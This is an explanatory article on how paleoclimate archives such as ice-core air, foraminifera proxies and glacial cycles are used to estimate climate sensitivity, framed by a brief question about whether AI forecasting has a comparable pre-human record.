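# Paleoclimate records as evidence from before human influence, and whether advanced AI has an equivalent

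## Climate sensitivity and the records that predate human influence

Paleoclimatology is the study of Earth's climate before the age of thermometers, using natural archives such as air bubbles in polar ice, fossil shells in seafloor mud, and pollen in lake beds. As Tierney, Poulsen and colleagues recount in *Past climates inform our future* (2020), the seventeenth-century English physicist Robert Hooke concluded from the large turtles and ammonites in Jurassic rocks that England had once been much warmer. Researchers now use such archives to work out how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and nearly all of the record formed before people could have disturbed it. People who try to foresee what advanced artificial intelligence will do would like a similar past case, one that shows how such a system behaves before anyone builds it. They have proposed several, above all human evolution.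 Whether any of these can provide comparable evidence depends on what makes the climate record useful as evidence.

Climate scientists want to know *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled while ice sheets and vegetation stay as they are. In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range.

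### The energy balance

Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it to space as infrared radiation. In a steady climate the two flows match. Extra carbon dioxide lets less infrared escape, so more energy comes in than goes out and the planet warms. A warmer planet radiates more, and the warming stops when the flows match again. In 2020 Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, built their analysis on the standard equation for this, which, leaving aside random variability, reads:

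ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

Here ΔN is the change in the net flow of energy into the planet, in watts per square metre (W/m²), and ΔT is the change in average surface temperature. ΔF is the *radiative forcing*, a change in the energy balance that comes from outside the feedbacks under study. A *feedback* is any effect of warming that alters the energy balance. The *climate feedback parameter*, λ, is the change in the net inflow per degree of warming from all feedbacks combined. It has to be negative, or warming would cause more warming without limit.

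Once the climate has settled, ΔN is zero and ΔT = −ΔF/λ. For a doubling of carbon dioxide this gives the equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS:

ECS = −ΔF(2×CO2)/λ

Sherwood and colleagues estimate the forcing from a doubling of CO₂ at 4.0 W/m². If warming changed only how strongly the planet radiates, an effect called the Planck feedback (−3.2 W/m² per degree), the sensitivity would be 4.0/3.2, or 1.25 °C. But warmer air also holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Together with a related change in how temperature falls with height, this adds 1.15 W/m² per degree to the feedback. Melting snow and sea ice uncover darker surfaces and add about 0.3. With these effects included, λ is −1.75 and the sensitivity is 2.3 °C.

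Clouds are the hardest part to estimate. If they add +0.4 (a figure chosen only for illustration), λ becomes −1.35 and the sensitivity 3.0 °C. If they add +0.8, the sensitivity becomes 4.2 °C. The second 0.4 adds nearly twice as much warming as the first because λ, the divisor, is closer to zero. This is why high sensitivities are much harder to rule out than low ones.

The equation also describes a climate that has not reached equilibrium. With λ at −1.35 and carbon dioxide doubled, a planet that has warmed by 1 °C still takes in 2.65 W/m² more than it loses. Most of that heat goes into the ocean, and the surface keeps warming for centuries.

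Estimates of climate sensitivity differ a little in how long they let the climate adjust. Sherwood and colleagues extrapolate from the first 150 years after a simulated quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In the long model runs they examined, warming per doubling at full equilibrium was only about 6 percent higher than this method gives, though the uncertainty was wide. *Earth system sensitivity* is a separate measure that also includes slow responses such as the retreat of ice sheets, which can take thousands of years.

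Anyone who works with ancient climates has to distinguish Earth system sensitivity from climate sensitivity, because the same measurements can give values that differ by a factor of two. For example, a past world might have been 6 °C warmer than the pre-industrial one, with twice the carbon dioxide (a forcing of 4 W/m²) and so little ice that the darker land absorbed another 4 W/m². Comparing the warming with carbon dioxide alone gives an Earth system sensitivity of 6 °C per doubling. Including the missing ice in ΔF as a second forcing gives a λ of −1.33 W/m² per °C and a climate sensitivity of 3 °C.

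News about climate sensitivity in the distant past often concerns long-term sensitivity. *研究显示地球过去温暖时期气温低于此前估计* (张, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report from July 2026, describes how an international team that included University of Leeds researchers reconstructed temperatures over the past 540 million years from the chemical weathering of rocks and from climate models. The team estimated that warm periods were about 10 °C above pre-industrial levels, cooler than earlier estimates, and concluded that long-term sensitivity may be lower than some recent studies had suggested. Over millions of years, rock weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, so the result does not apply directly to the next century or two.

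### The lines of evidence

A line of evidence, in the sense that matters here, is a body of data and method that could be wrong without the others being wrong for the same reason. Climate sensitivity has four:

- process understanding, which means working out each feedback from physics, satellite observations and detailed simulations, and adding them up as in the example above;
- the thermometer record since about 1870;
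- cold climates of the past, chiefly the last ice age;
- warm climates of the past.

Sherwood and colleagues treat evidence from cold and warm past climates as two parts of a single line of paleoclimate evidence. Their combined estimate of climate sensitivity is 2.6 to 3.9 °C, a range they give a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

The modern temperature record is rich, but it can't determine climate sensitivity precisely, so researchers also need fossils. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes how research teams take around a billion surface readings, correct them for changes of instrument and site, convert each into a departure from the local average and combine them on a global grid. They find about 1 °C of warming since the late nineteenth century. λ is hard to estimate from that figure because the ocean is still taking up heat, the cooling from industrial haze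 is poorly known, and the places that have warmed fastest so far are probably not the ones that will warm most in the end. Sherwood and colleagues found that the historical record fits best with a sensitivity of 3.8 °C but is compatible with anything from 1.9 to 20 °C or more, so it sets a good lower bound but almost no upper bound. Tierney and colleagues note that some models with low sensitivity and some with high sensitivity reproduce the warming that thermometers have measured.

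Studying past climates avoids much of this difficulty. The changes were larger, so the signal is easier to detect. The warm periods had carbon dioxide levels from about 400 to 2,000 parts per million (ppm), the range that emissions scenarios for the coming centuries cover, and they provide the only observations of a world much warmer than today's. Many past climates stayed nearly steady for centuries or millennia, so researchers can set ΔN to zero and don't need to measure the heat going into the ocean. The causes were natural, such as shifts in Earth's orbit or volcanic gas, so researchers don't have to subtract the effect of haze from factories.

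Ancient climates are also useful for testing climate models. Modellers often tune a model to match the pre-industrial or historical climate, so its success there proves little. Ancient climates provide a separate test because they were not used in the tuning. Models have often failed this test, simulating past warm periods as too cold, with too much temperature contrast between the equator and the poles. Tierney and colleagues accept that no past climate is a perfect *analogue*, or stand-in, for the future one. They count the differences as a strength, since a model that works only under present conditions will fail where conditions differ.

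The drawback of using past climates is that vegetation, dust, mountains and, far enough back, the positions of the continents all changed along with carbon dioxide, and each change has to be included in ΔF or in the error bars. The feedbacks may also have had a different strength in a glacial or an ice-free world, in which case a λ estimated from the past needs correcting before it is applied to the future.

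### Proxies and dates

Researchers infer the temperature of the Pliocene ocean from a *proxy*, a measurable trace of a condition that they cannot measure directly. One such proxy is the ratio of magnesium to calcium in the fossil shells of foraminifera, which are single-celled sea creatures. Their shells are made of calcium carbonate, but a little magnesium replaces some of the calcium, and more does so in warmer water. Researchers calibrate this relation on recent shells from water of known temperature, then use it to calculate the temperature at which fossil shells from a layer of seafloor sediment grew. The method assumes that the magnesium-to-calcium ratio of seawater at that time is known and that the shells have not partly dissolved since. Both assumptions can fail, and the first is less certain for older shells.

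Carbon dioxide is easier to measure for periods covered by ice cores, because the ice holds samples of the old air. The gas's carbon isotopes (forms of carbon that differ in weight) also help show where it came from, so ice cores provide evidence both of how climate responds to carbon dioxide and of how the carbon cycle responds to climate, as Bauska (2024) explains in a review. For older periods, researchers estimate carbon dioxide from boron isotopes in shells or the density of pores on fossil leaves. Tierney and colleagues warn that all of these methods rest on assumptions about ancient chemistry and biology that nobody fully understands.

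The intervals below matter most for climate sensitivity. The dates and conditions for those before the Holocene come from *AR6 WGI Chapter 02*, part of the IPCC's sixth assessment.

| Interval | Dates | Climate, relative to 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) | 55.9–55.7 million years ago | Rapid warming after a large release of carbon into ocean and air |
| Early Eocene warm period | 53–49 million years ago | 10–18 °C warmer; carbon dioxide above 1,000 ppm; no polar ice |
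| Mid-Pliocene warm period | 3.3–3.0 million years ago | 2.5–4.0 °C warmer; carbon dioxide 360–420 ppm |
| Last Interglacial | 129,000–116,000 years ago | 0.5–1.5 °C warmer; smaller ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica |
| Last Glacial Maximum | 23,000–19,000 years ago | Colder; less carbon dioxide; ice over much of North America and northwest Eurasia |
| Holocene | about the last 11,000 years | The present warm period, in which farming spread |

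### Where human influence begins

Climate scientists usually end the pre-industrial period at 1750, before the industrial rise in greenhouse gases, or at 1850. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* uses 1850–1900 as an approximation to pre-industrial conditions because that is the earliest period with enough observations around the globe. Greenhouse gas concentrations had already risen by 2.5 percent between 1750 and 1850, according to a CNN report by Mooney that nongnghiepmoitruong.vn (2025) republished. GloSAT, a British project on early temperatures, estimates on its page *estimating how the global climate has changed over the industrial era* that the 1850–1900 baseline may miss 0.0 to 0.2 °C of warming. *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change*, by the project's researchers Morice, Berry and colleagues, has since extended the thermometer record back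 to the 1780s.

*The Anthropogenic Greenhouse Era Began Thousands of Years Ago* (Ruddiman, 2003) makes a bolder claim, that early farmers changed the atmosphere thousands of years before industrialization. For 350,000 years methane had risen and fallen with a 23,000-year cycle in Earth's orbit, because stronger summer sunshine strengthens tropical monsoons, whose rains flood wetlands that give off methane. On that pattern methane should have fallen to about 450 parts per billion just before industrialization. Instead, it fell until 5,000 years ago and then climbed to 700. Carbon dioxide broke its pattern earlier. In each of the three previous interglacials, the warm spells between ice ages, it peaked and then declined for more than 10,000 years. This time it began to rise 8,000 years ago and reached 280–285 ppm, where Ruddiman expected 240–245. He attributed the extra carbon dioxide to forest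 clearance and the extra methane to rice paddies. He estimated that together they warmed the planet by about 0.8 °C and prevented a new glaciation in northeastern Canada.

The main reply to Ruddiman uses carbon isotopes. Plants take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so carbon from felled forests lowers the share of carbon-13 in the air. *Stable isotope constraints on Holocene carbon cycle changes* (Elsig, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) tracked that share through 11,000 years of air from an Antarctic ice core. If the land had supplied the whole late rise in carbon dioxide of about 20 ppm, the isotope measure should have dropped by 0.25 parts per thousand, but it dropped by about 0.05. From this, the paper's model estimated a net release from land of 36 ± 37 billion tonnes of carbon over the last 5,000 years, while Ruddiman's full anomaly required about 320 billion.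 The paper attributed most of the rise to coral reefs, which release carbon dioxide as they grow, and to the sea, which was still adjusting chemically to the regrowth of vegetation after the ice age.

Ruddiman's answer is that a net figure can hide a large release of carbon from land clearance. Ruddiman (2018), in *Pre-industrial anthropogenic CO2 emissions*, pointed out that northern peat bogs had buried about 300 billion tonnes of plant carbon in the last 7,000 years, enough to offset an equally large release. *Massive losses and gains of northern land carbon stocks* (2025) puts peat growth up to the present at 450 ± 162 billion tonnes and accepts that this leaves room for other sources of carbon dioxide. But Stocker, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Holocene peatland and ice-core data constraints*, took peat into account and still found no support for a purely human cause of the 20 ppm rise.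 Carbon dioxide also rose at similar rates in two older interglacials, before farming existed, according to an article from Past Global Changes, a research network.

Ruddiman (2007), in *The Early Anthropogenic Hypothesis*, conceded that carbon from early deforestation explains only about a quarter of the carbon dioxide anomaly and attributed the rest to feedbacks. Vavrus and colleagues, in *Glacial Inception in Marine Isotope Stage 19* (2018), used larger estimates of how much land each early farmer cleared. This raised the direct share to 24 ppm out of 40, with a warmer ocean releasing the remainder. The strong version of the hypothesis therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller early contribution is hard to exclude because the uncertainty in the peat figure alone is half of what Ruddiman needs.

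Estimates of climate sensitivity depend little on whether Ruddiman's hypothesis is correct. The Last Glacial Maximum ended some 11,000 years before the first forest clearance he invokes, and the Pliocene and the PETM are millions of years older. If he is right, farmers caused part of the 280 ppm of carbon dioxide in the pre-industrial atmosphere, which researchers use as the baseline for comparison with those climates. The comparison would still work, because it requires only the carbon dioxide concentration and temperature in each period, and carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared whatever its source.

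## What air trapped in ice shows about carbon dioxide

The air bubbles in Antarctic ice give a direct record of carbon dioxide over the last 800,000 years. Precise routine measurements of the open air began only in 1958, so the pre-industrial figure of about 280 ppm also comes from the ice.

### How snow seals in air

In central Antarctica, snow hardly ever melts. Each snowfall buries the one before, and the growing weight packs the grains into *firn*, compacted snow with connected pores. Air moves through these pores, so gas far below the surface still mixes slowly with the atmosphere. At a depth between about 50 and 120 metres, the grains are packed so tightly that the pores close, and the firn becomes ice with the remaining air trapped in bubbles.

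The air in a bubble is therefore younger than the ice around it. Snow can take centuries to sink to the depth where its pores close, and fresh air keeps reaching it for most of that time. The age gap depends mainly on snowfall. *Revised records of atmospheric trace gases* (Rubino, Etheridge and colleagues, 2019) reports that a year's snow makes 1.4 metres of ice at the snowiest drilling site on Law Dome, a small ice sheet on the East Antarctic coast. The gap there is only about 30 years. On the high plateau, where a year's snow adds a few centimetres of ice, the gap is thousands of years.

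Researchers use nitrogen to estimate the age gap between the ice and the air trapped in it. In the still air of the firn, the compacting snow above the ice, gravity draws the heavier isotope, nitrogen-15, slightly towards the bottom, and a deeper column of firn produces a larger excess. The share of nitrogen-15 in the open atmosphere barely changes over a million years, so the excess in a bubble indicates how deep the bubble was when it closed. A model of how fast the snow builds up and compacts then converts that depth into years. An error in this estimate shifts the carbon dioxide record, which comes from the gas, relative to the temperature record, which comes from the ice, and so affects any judgement about which changed first.

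Diffusion mixes air of different ages before the pores close, and the pores at a given depth don't all close in the same year. A sample from Law Dome therefore averages the atmosphere across a decade or two, and one from the plateau across centuries. A brief spike in carbon dioxide would look lower and longer in a plateau core than it really was.

### Getting the air out

To release the air for carbon dioxide measurements, laboratories have to break the ice up dry or turn it straight into vapour. Melting it would be easier, but carbon dioxide dissolves in meltwater and reacts with the dust in it. Successful reconstructions began in the early 1980s, as Silva (2022) recounts in a doctoral thesis at the University of Bern, and they have depended on slow work with hand-sized pieces of ice, one at a time.

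At the Australian laboratory that analyses the Law Dome cores, technicians saw off the outer 5 to 20 millimetres, cool about a kilogram of ice to −80 °C and put it in a perforated steel cylinder. They pump out the surrounding air and shake the cylinder for ten minutes, which grates the ice and releases about 70 millilitres of old air. One cold trap removes the water vapour, and a second, much colder trap at −253 °C collects the sample. Within a day, a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its component gases, measures the carbon dioxide.

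Any of these steps could add or remove a little carbon dioxide. To find out how much, Rubino and colleagues put air of known composition through the whole procedure, sometimes with ice they had frozen slowly enough to leave no visible bubbles. They use the difference between the known and measured values to correct the results from real samples. They also correct for gravity, which concentrates carbon dioxide at the bottom of the firn as it does heavy nitrogen.

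### What can alter the air

Greenland's ice has no reliable carbon dioxide record. It contains more impurities than Antarctic ice, and these most likely react with acid or hydrogen peroxide to produce carbon dioxide inside the ice. Microbes also prevented an accurate reading in the oldest samples from one set of Antarctic "blue ice" cores, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Such cores are drilled where ancient ice has come close to the surface, and they offer isolated snapshots of very old air.

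Pressure causes a different problem. At Dome C, on the East Antarctic plateau, the bubbles disappear between about 600 and 1,200 metres down as the air passes into clathrates, solid crystals in which cages of water molecules hold the gas. Within that zone, the remaining bubbles contain less carbon dioxide than the crystals beside them. Crushing the ice releases air more readily from the bubbles than from the crystals, so the measured value is too low. Below the zone all the air is in crystals, and researchers had thought that crushing gave accurate values there, even though it released only about half the gas.

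In 2015 Bereiter, Eggleston and colleagues showed in *Revision of the EPICA Dome C CO2 record from 800 to 600kyr* that the original carbon dioxide readings from the deepest 200 metres of the Dome C core were too low. They made 107 new measurements on the core's deepest 400 metres with three independent instruments: the original crusher, a centrifuge that shaves the ice and frees at least 90 percent of the air, and a device that turns the ice to vapour and frees all of it. They also compared two lengthwise cuts of the same core. One had been stored for years in European freezers at about −22 °C, and the other in an Antarctic snow cave at about −54 °C. The values were low only when the crusher was used on the ice stored at the warmer temperature. The error grew with depth and reached about 10 ppm at the bottom. Two measurements from 2006 had already shown signs of this error, but researchers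 at the time took them for outliers.

Nobody has fully explained this 10 ppm error. But measurements with the more efficient instruments and measurements of the colder ice gave about the same size for it, so the team could correct the record. The error is also small compared with the swings of 80 to 100 ppm between cold and warm periods.

### Checks against other cores and the open air

Carbon dioxide made inside the ice should vary with local dust, temperature and snowfall, while carbon dioxide in the air is nearly uniform across Antarctica. If cores from very different sites agree, chemical changes in the ice are unlikely to explain what they have in common. Cores from Law Dome, the South Pole and Dronning Maud Land agree over recent centuries, once researchers allow for how much each site blurs the record.

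A core from West Antarctica matches Law Dome less well, with 3 ppm more carbon dioxide on average and no dip around the year 1610. The two laboratories got matching results when they compared their measurements, so Rubino and colleagues suspect that the West Antarctic ice has produced a little carbon dioxide of its own. Over longer periods, Bereiter and colleagues found that overlapping cores mostly confirm one another, with offsets of a few ppm in short sections. For the time before 450,000 years ago, though, they had no second core to compare with Dome C.

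Law Dome allows a more direct test because its ice record overlaps with modern measurements. So much snow falls there that when drilling began in 1987, bubbles had closed around air from the 1970s. Researchers also pumped air out of the firn. In 1993, they obtained air dating back, on average, to 1976 at the snowiest site. In 1997, they reached air from about 1940 at a site with about a seventh of the snowfall. Concentrations in the ice, the firn and the open atmosphere match closely where the records overlap.

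This tests the whole procedure, from the closing of the pores to the calibration of the instruments. But it covers only a few decades, so it can't rule out slow changes over hundreds of thousands of years. The evidence against such changes is that the cores agree with each other and that the deep ice still has large, regular swings that follow the ice ages.

### The 800,000-year record

The European Project for Ice Coring in Antarctica (EPICA) drilled more than three kilometres into the ice at Dome C. *High-resolution carbon dioxide concentration record 650,000-800,000 years before present* (Lüthi et al., 2008) used the lowest 200 metres to extend the carbon dioxide record from 650,000 to 800,000 years, adding two complete glacial cycles. Across all 800,000 years, carbon dioxide rises and falls with Antarctic temperature.

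The carbon dioxide concentration was usually between 180 and 200 ppm in the coldest parts of the ice ages. It mostly reached 260 to 300 ppm in the warm interglacials of the last 450,000 years. Earlier interglacials were weaker, and in one of them, about 700,000 years ago, the concentration peaked at only 244 ppm. The corrected record ranges from 173.7 ppm, about 667,000 years ago, to about 300 ppm.

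Before the correction for the crusher, carbon dioxide levels between 799,000 and 650,000 years ago seemed to be about 10 ppm lower than expected from Antarctic temperature. The correction raised the average for that period by 5.6 ppm, which removed roughly half the discrepancy. Bereiter and colleagues think the rest is real, though they allow that it could be peculiar to this core.

### Beyond EPICA

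To get a second, older deep core, the Beyond EPICA project drilled through 2,800 metres of ice at Little Dome C over four field seasons, reaching bedrock in the Antarctic summer of 2024–25. The project's coordinator, Barbante (2025), reports in *Beyond EPICA* that the core gives a continuous record of at least 1.2 million years. The ice just above the rock may be older still, but it is heavily deformed and possibly mixed or refrozen, according to Cambridge's Department of Earth Sciences.

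The project's main target is the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, between about 1.25 million and 800,000 years ago, when ice ages became more severe and the interval between them lengthened from about 41,000 years to roughly 100,000. The variations in Earth's orbit that pace the ice ages didn't change, so something within the climate system must have changed, and a long decline in carbon dioxide is one candidate.

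Researchers have very little ice to work with. The deepest 100 metres may span the time from about 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, according to Klüssendorf and colleagues in the European Geosciences Union session abstracts *Beyond EPICA* (2026). Each metre would then cover about 8,000 years, whereas a single year leaves 1.4 metres at Law Dome. The Bern laboratory keeps the samples at −50 °C and vaporizes them with a laser, Swissinfo reports. It needs only 10 to 15 grams of ice, which give 1 or 2 millilitres of air, to measure carbon dioxide and its isotopes along with methane and nitrous oxide.

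The team presented its first carbon dioxide record at the Union's meeting in Vienna in May 2026. *The first coarse-resolution Beyond EPICA CO2 record covering the Mid-Pleistocene Transition* (Krauss, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first ice-core data able to capture the swings in carbon dioxide between glacial and interglacial periods across the transition. A companion abstract, *The first millennial-resolution triple greenhouse gas record* (Fischer, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), adds that the preliminary results show these swings clearly but very little long-term change. This fits poorly with the idea that a steady decline in carbon dioxide caused the transition.

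*Ancient ice core could help explain mysterious shift in Earth's ice ages* (Cutts, 2026), a news report in the journal *Science*, says that carbon dioxide jumped by 50 ppm within a few thousand years about 950,000 years ago, then sank to 170 ppm, the lowest value in any continuous ice core. The low coincides with the first true 100,000-year cycle. Both carbon dioxide figures are best treated as provisional, because neither of the team's two abstracts gives a concentration measured in the core.

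The claim of a record low also rests on a small margin. The 173.7 ppm from Dome C has an uncertainty of about 2 ppm, and different instruments can disagree by another 2 ppm, so the two lows may be practically equal. There is better evidence that carbon dioxide was unusually low around this time. In the same EGU session, Rae and colleagues reported notably low levels during a deep glaciation about 900,000 years ago. They used boron isotopes in shells from sediment in three oceans, a method with quite different sources of error from measuring air in ice.

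Some doubts remain about the oldest part of the core. Klüssendorf and colleagues date the ice partly by matching oxygen isotopes in the trapped air to Earth's orbital cycles, but that signal is much weaker in ice older than 1.1 million years because gas has diffused through it. If carbon dioxide has diffused in the same way, its oldest peaks and lows were sharper than the core shows. Other teams are checking for folded or missing layers. The core clearly preserves one useful marker, a spike of beryllium-10 from the last reversal of Earth's magnetic field about 780,000 years ago.

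### Today's level and the speed of the rise

In May 2026 Cutts put the present concentration at above 420 ppm. That is at least 120 ppm higher than anything in the 800,000-year record, in which the lowest and highest levels differ by only about 126 ppm. None of the errors described above is nearly large enough to explain the difference. The new core is also unlikely to show levels close to today's, because a jump of 50 ppm from the highest level at Dome C would still reach only 350 ppm.

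The speed of the rise is harder to compare, since slow-forming ice blurs fast changes. The jump 950,000 years ago averaged 1 to 2.5 ppm per century, depending on how long "a few thousand years" is taken to be, and parts of it may have been much faster. Snowier sites preserve more detail. In *Southern Ocean drives multidecadal atmospheric CO2 rise during Heinrich Stadials* (2024), Wendt and colleagues found a rise of 14 ppm in about 55 years in the West Antarctic core, during a cold spell of the last ice age. The modern rates in the table are calculated from starting levels of 280 ppm in 1750 and 315 ppm in 1958, and they are minimums because the present level is above 420 ppm.

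| Rise | Size | Time taken | Average rate per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 950,000 years ago, Beyond EPICA | About 50 ppm | A few thousand years | 1–2.5 ppm |
| About 39,000 years ago, West Antarctica | 14 ppm | About 55 years | 25 ppm |
| 1750 to 2026 | Over 140 ppm | 276 years | Over 50 ppm |
| 1958 to 2026 | Over 105 ppm | 68 years | Over 150 ppm |

The rise since 1958 has been at least six times as fast as the West Antarctic jump, and it has gone on longer. A spike that lasted only a few decades might well not show up in the older core from Dome C. But a rise like the present one would have left a long stretch of high values, because the ocean and rocks need many thousands of years to remove a large pulse of carbon dioxide completely. The Dome C core has no values above 300 ppm.

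The present level is therefore abnormal for the period that the cores cover. This doesn't prove that people caused it, because carbon dioxide has also risen without them. To identify the cause, researchers need to know where the carbon came from. The share of carbon-13 in the same Law Dome air falls steeply after industrialization, as it should if the added carbon came from plants or from fuels made of ancient plants. Radiocarbon helps to separate these two sources, since the radiocarbon in coal and oil has decayed away because they are so old. According to records of fuel burned and forest cleared, people have emitted more than twice as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere has gained. The land and the ocean together must therefore have absorbed carbon over the industrial era, and cannot have been the source of the increase.

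The carbon dioxide concentration determines the forcing, but not how much warming follows. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, which Sherwood and colleagues estimate at 4.0 W/m². The rise from 280 to 420 ppm is 0.58 of a doubling, so it adds about 2.3 W/m². Converting this forcing to degrees of warming requires a value for λ, which researchers have to estimate by comparing the gas record with past temperatures.

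## Glacial cycles as a measurement of climate response

The ice ages give researchers their best chance to estimate λ by comparing gases with temperatures. Ice cores record the gases, and sediments record the temperatures and the volume of ice. Between the Last Glacial Maximum and the mid-nineteenth century, carbon dioxide rose from about 190 to 284 ppm and the planet warmed by roughly 5 to 7 °C. But carbon dioxide didn't start the warming and didn't act alone, so attributing all the warming to it would give far too high a climate sensitivity. Researchers first have to work out what started the cycles and how much each amplifier added.

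### How the orbit paces the ice ages

Slow changes in Earth's orbit and axis alter how sunlight falls on the planet. The orbit grows more and less elliptical over roughly 100,000 and 400,000 years. The tilt of the axis increases and decreases slightly over about 41,000 years, and summers near the poles are cooler when the tilt is smaller. The date on which Earth passes closest to the Sun, now in early January, drifts through the calendar in about 21,000 years. This drift, called precession, has more effect when the orbit is more elliptical. Hain and Sigman (2026) explain in *Milankovitch theory in the Earth System* that tilt and precession move sunlight between latitudes and seasons but barely change the total the planet receives in a year.

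In the early twentieth century, Milutin Milankovitch calculated these changes and argued that summers at about 65° north determine whether an ice age begins. Winters there are cold enough for snow in any case. If summers are too cool to melt it, the snow piles up year after year and becomes an ice sheet.

Snow that survives the summer can reduce the absorbed sunlight by more than the orbital change does. As the orbit changes, midsummer sunlight at 65° north varies between about 450 and 515 W/m². Snow-free ground reflects about a fifth of it, so the full drop of 65 W/m² reduces the energy absorbed by 52 W/m². If melting snow lasts through the summer and raises the reflected share to two fifths, the total loss is about 142 W/m², and the brighter surface causes 90 of that. (These are local midsummer figures and can't be compared with a global forcing.) A growing ice sheet also raises its own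 surface into colder air. Both effects make ice sheets slow to switch between growth and retreat, and an ice sheet needs a colder climate to form than to persist.

For decades nobody could test the orbital theory well, because dates older than about 150,000 years were too uncertain. Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton (1976), in *Variations in the Earth's Orbit*, avoided this problem by testing the lengths of the cycles. They took two sediment cores from the southern Indian Ocean, together covering 450,000 years. Every 10 centimetres they measured oxygen isotopes in foraminifera, which mainly track the volume of northern ice. They also estimated summer sea temperature from the mix of radiolarians, another group of single-celled plankton, and counted one other radiolarian species that seems to track the structure of the surface water. They assumed that mud built up steadily between a few dated layers,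 then used spectral analysis, which splits an irregular record into regular cycles of different lengths.

If tilt and precession drove the climate, the record should contain two cycles whose lengths differ by a factor of about 1.8. This ratio is a good test because a wrong sedimentation rate would stretch both cycles equally. In the two cores, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.9. The cores showed cycles of about 23,000, 42,000 and 100,000 years, which accounted for about 10, 25 and 50 percent of the variation, respectively. Hays and colleagues later shifted some of their older dates by up to 3 percent to match the orbit better, but the ratio test didn't depend on those changes.

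The largest of these cycles is the hardest to explain, because the shape of the orbit changes with a period near 100,000 years but hardly affects sunlight by itself. Hays and colleagues therefore suggested that the climate responds out of proportion to the change in sunlight, for instance because ice sheets shrink faster than they grow. Fifty years later, Hain and Sigman still consider the problem unsolved. Ice sheets may survive one or two warm phases of the tilt cycle before they collapse, or the climate may have a slow oscillation of its own, with the orbit setting only its timing.

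Milankovitch's theory also doesn't explain why the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere cooled in the last ice age, since bright ice cools mainly its own surroundings. Lower carbon dioxide can explain this because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. The leading explanation for the lower level is that changes in ocean circulation and plankton growth kept more carbon in the deep sea.

Researchers can estimate climate sensitivity without a full theory of the ice ages, because they compare two climates that each stayed nearly steady for thousands of years. They need to know the forcings in each climate, but not what caused the shift from one to the other. Sherwood and colleagues estimate that orbital differences changed the global yearly energy balance at the Last Glacial Maximum by only about 0.1 W/m², while ice, greenhouse gases, vegetation and dust together changed it by more than 8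 W/m².

### The objection that carbon dioxide came second

Early studies of the last deglaciation found that Antarctica began to warm 800 ± 600 years before carbon dioxide rose, according to *Antarctic temperature and CO2*, a later study of the same timing. Physics Today's *carbon dioxide drove the ending of the last glacial epoch* reports that critics often cite this lag against the view that greenhouse gases contribute much to global warming. They reason that a cause can't come after its effect, so the warming must have released the carbon dioxide and can't have been caused by it.

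Carbon dioxide did not trigger the end of the ice age, and warming helped release it from the ocean. But the released gas absorbs infrared like any other carbon dioxide, so it adds to the warming that released it. The lag would rule out carbon dioxide as the cause of the first few centuries of warming in Antarctica. The deglaciation took about 10,000 years, though, and the initial lag does not show how much of the later warming the gas caused.

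Warming from a loop of this kind can level off. Suppose that 1 °C of warming released enough carbon dioxide to cause another 0.3 °C (an invented figure). That 0.3 °C would release enough to cause a further 0.09 °C, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 °C.

Better dating has also reduced the estimated lag. Parrenin, Masson-Delmotte and colleagues (*Synchronous Change of Atmospheric CO2 and Antarctic Temperature*, 2013) used five Antarctic cores and re-estimated the age gap between ice and trapped air from nitrogen isotopes. They compared carbon dioxide with temperature at four moments in the last deglaciation when both trends changed abruptly, and found no significant lead or lag. The timing uncertainty was 90 to 160 years (one standard deviation), so a lag of a century is still possible, but one of 800 years is hard to reconcile with these results.

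For the second-to-last deglaciation, *Two-phase change in CO2, Antarctic temperature and global climate during Termination II* reports that carbon dioxide and Antarctic temperature began to rise together around 136,000 years ago, but that carbon dioxide lagged behind temperature between 130,500 and 129,000 years ago. So carbon dioxide does sometimes lag, as one would expect if several processes move carbon in and out of the ocean.

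Antarctica is also only one part of the world. In *Global warming preceded by increasing carbon dioxide concentrations during the last deglaciation* (2012), Shakun, Clark and colleagues built a global temperature record from 80 proxy records, 67 from the ocean and 13 from land, using 636 radiocarbon dates to constrain their ages. They averaged the records by area and compared the result with the carbon dioxide record from Dome C. To allow for errors, they repeated the comparison 1,000 times with randomly altered dates and temperatures.

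During the last deglaciation, global temperature lagged carbon dioxide by 460 ± 340 years. Carbon dioxide led temperature in 90 percent of the trials and lagged it in 6 percent. Northern Hemisphere temperature lagged carbon dioxide by 720 ± 330 years, while Southern Hemisphere temperature led it by 620 ± 660 years, a range that includes zero. The start of the deglaciation was an exception to the global pattern, because the world had already warmed by about 0.3 °C when carbon dioxide began to rise 17,500 years ago.

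Shakun and colleagues attribute the difference between the hemispheres to changes in the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north across the equator. On their account, stronger summer sunlight began to melt the northern ice sheets about 19,000 years ago. The fresh meltwater weakened the circulation, so more heat stayed in the south. Changes in the Southern Ocean then released carbon dioxide, which warmed both hemispheres.

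Shakun and colleagues tested this with a climate model. One simulation combined the changes in greenhouse gases, the orbit, ice sheets and meltwater, another included only the greenhouse gases, and another only the orbit. At the 80 sites, the greenhouse-gas run produced nearly the same warming as the combined run, and the orbital run produced very little. This comparison probably overstates carbon dioxide's role somewhat, because melting ice would have had its greatest effect near the ice sheets, and most of the sites are far from them, along ocean margins. The researchers also chose the model's meltwater to match climate records from the North Atlantic, so the model's agreement with the records there is not an independent test.

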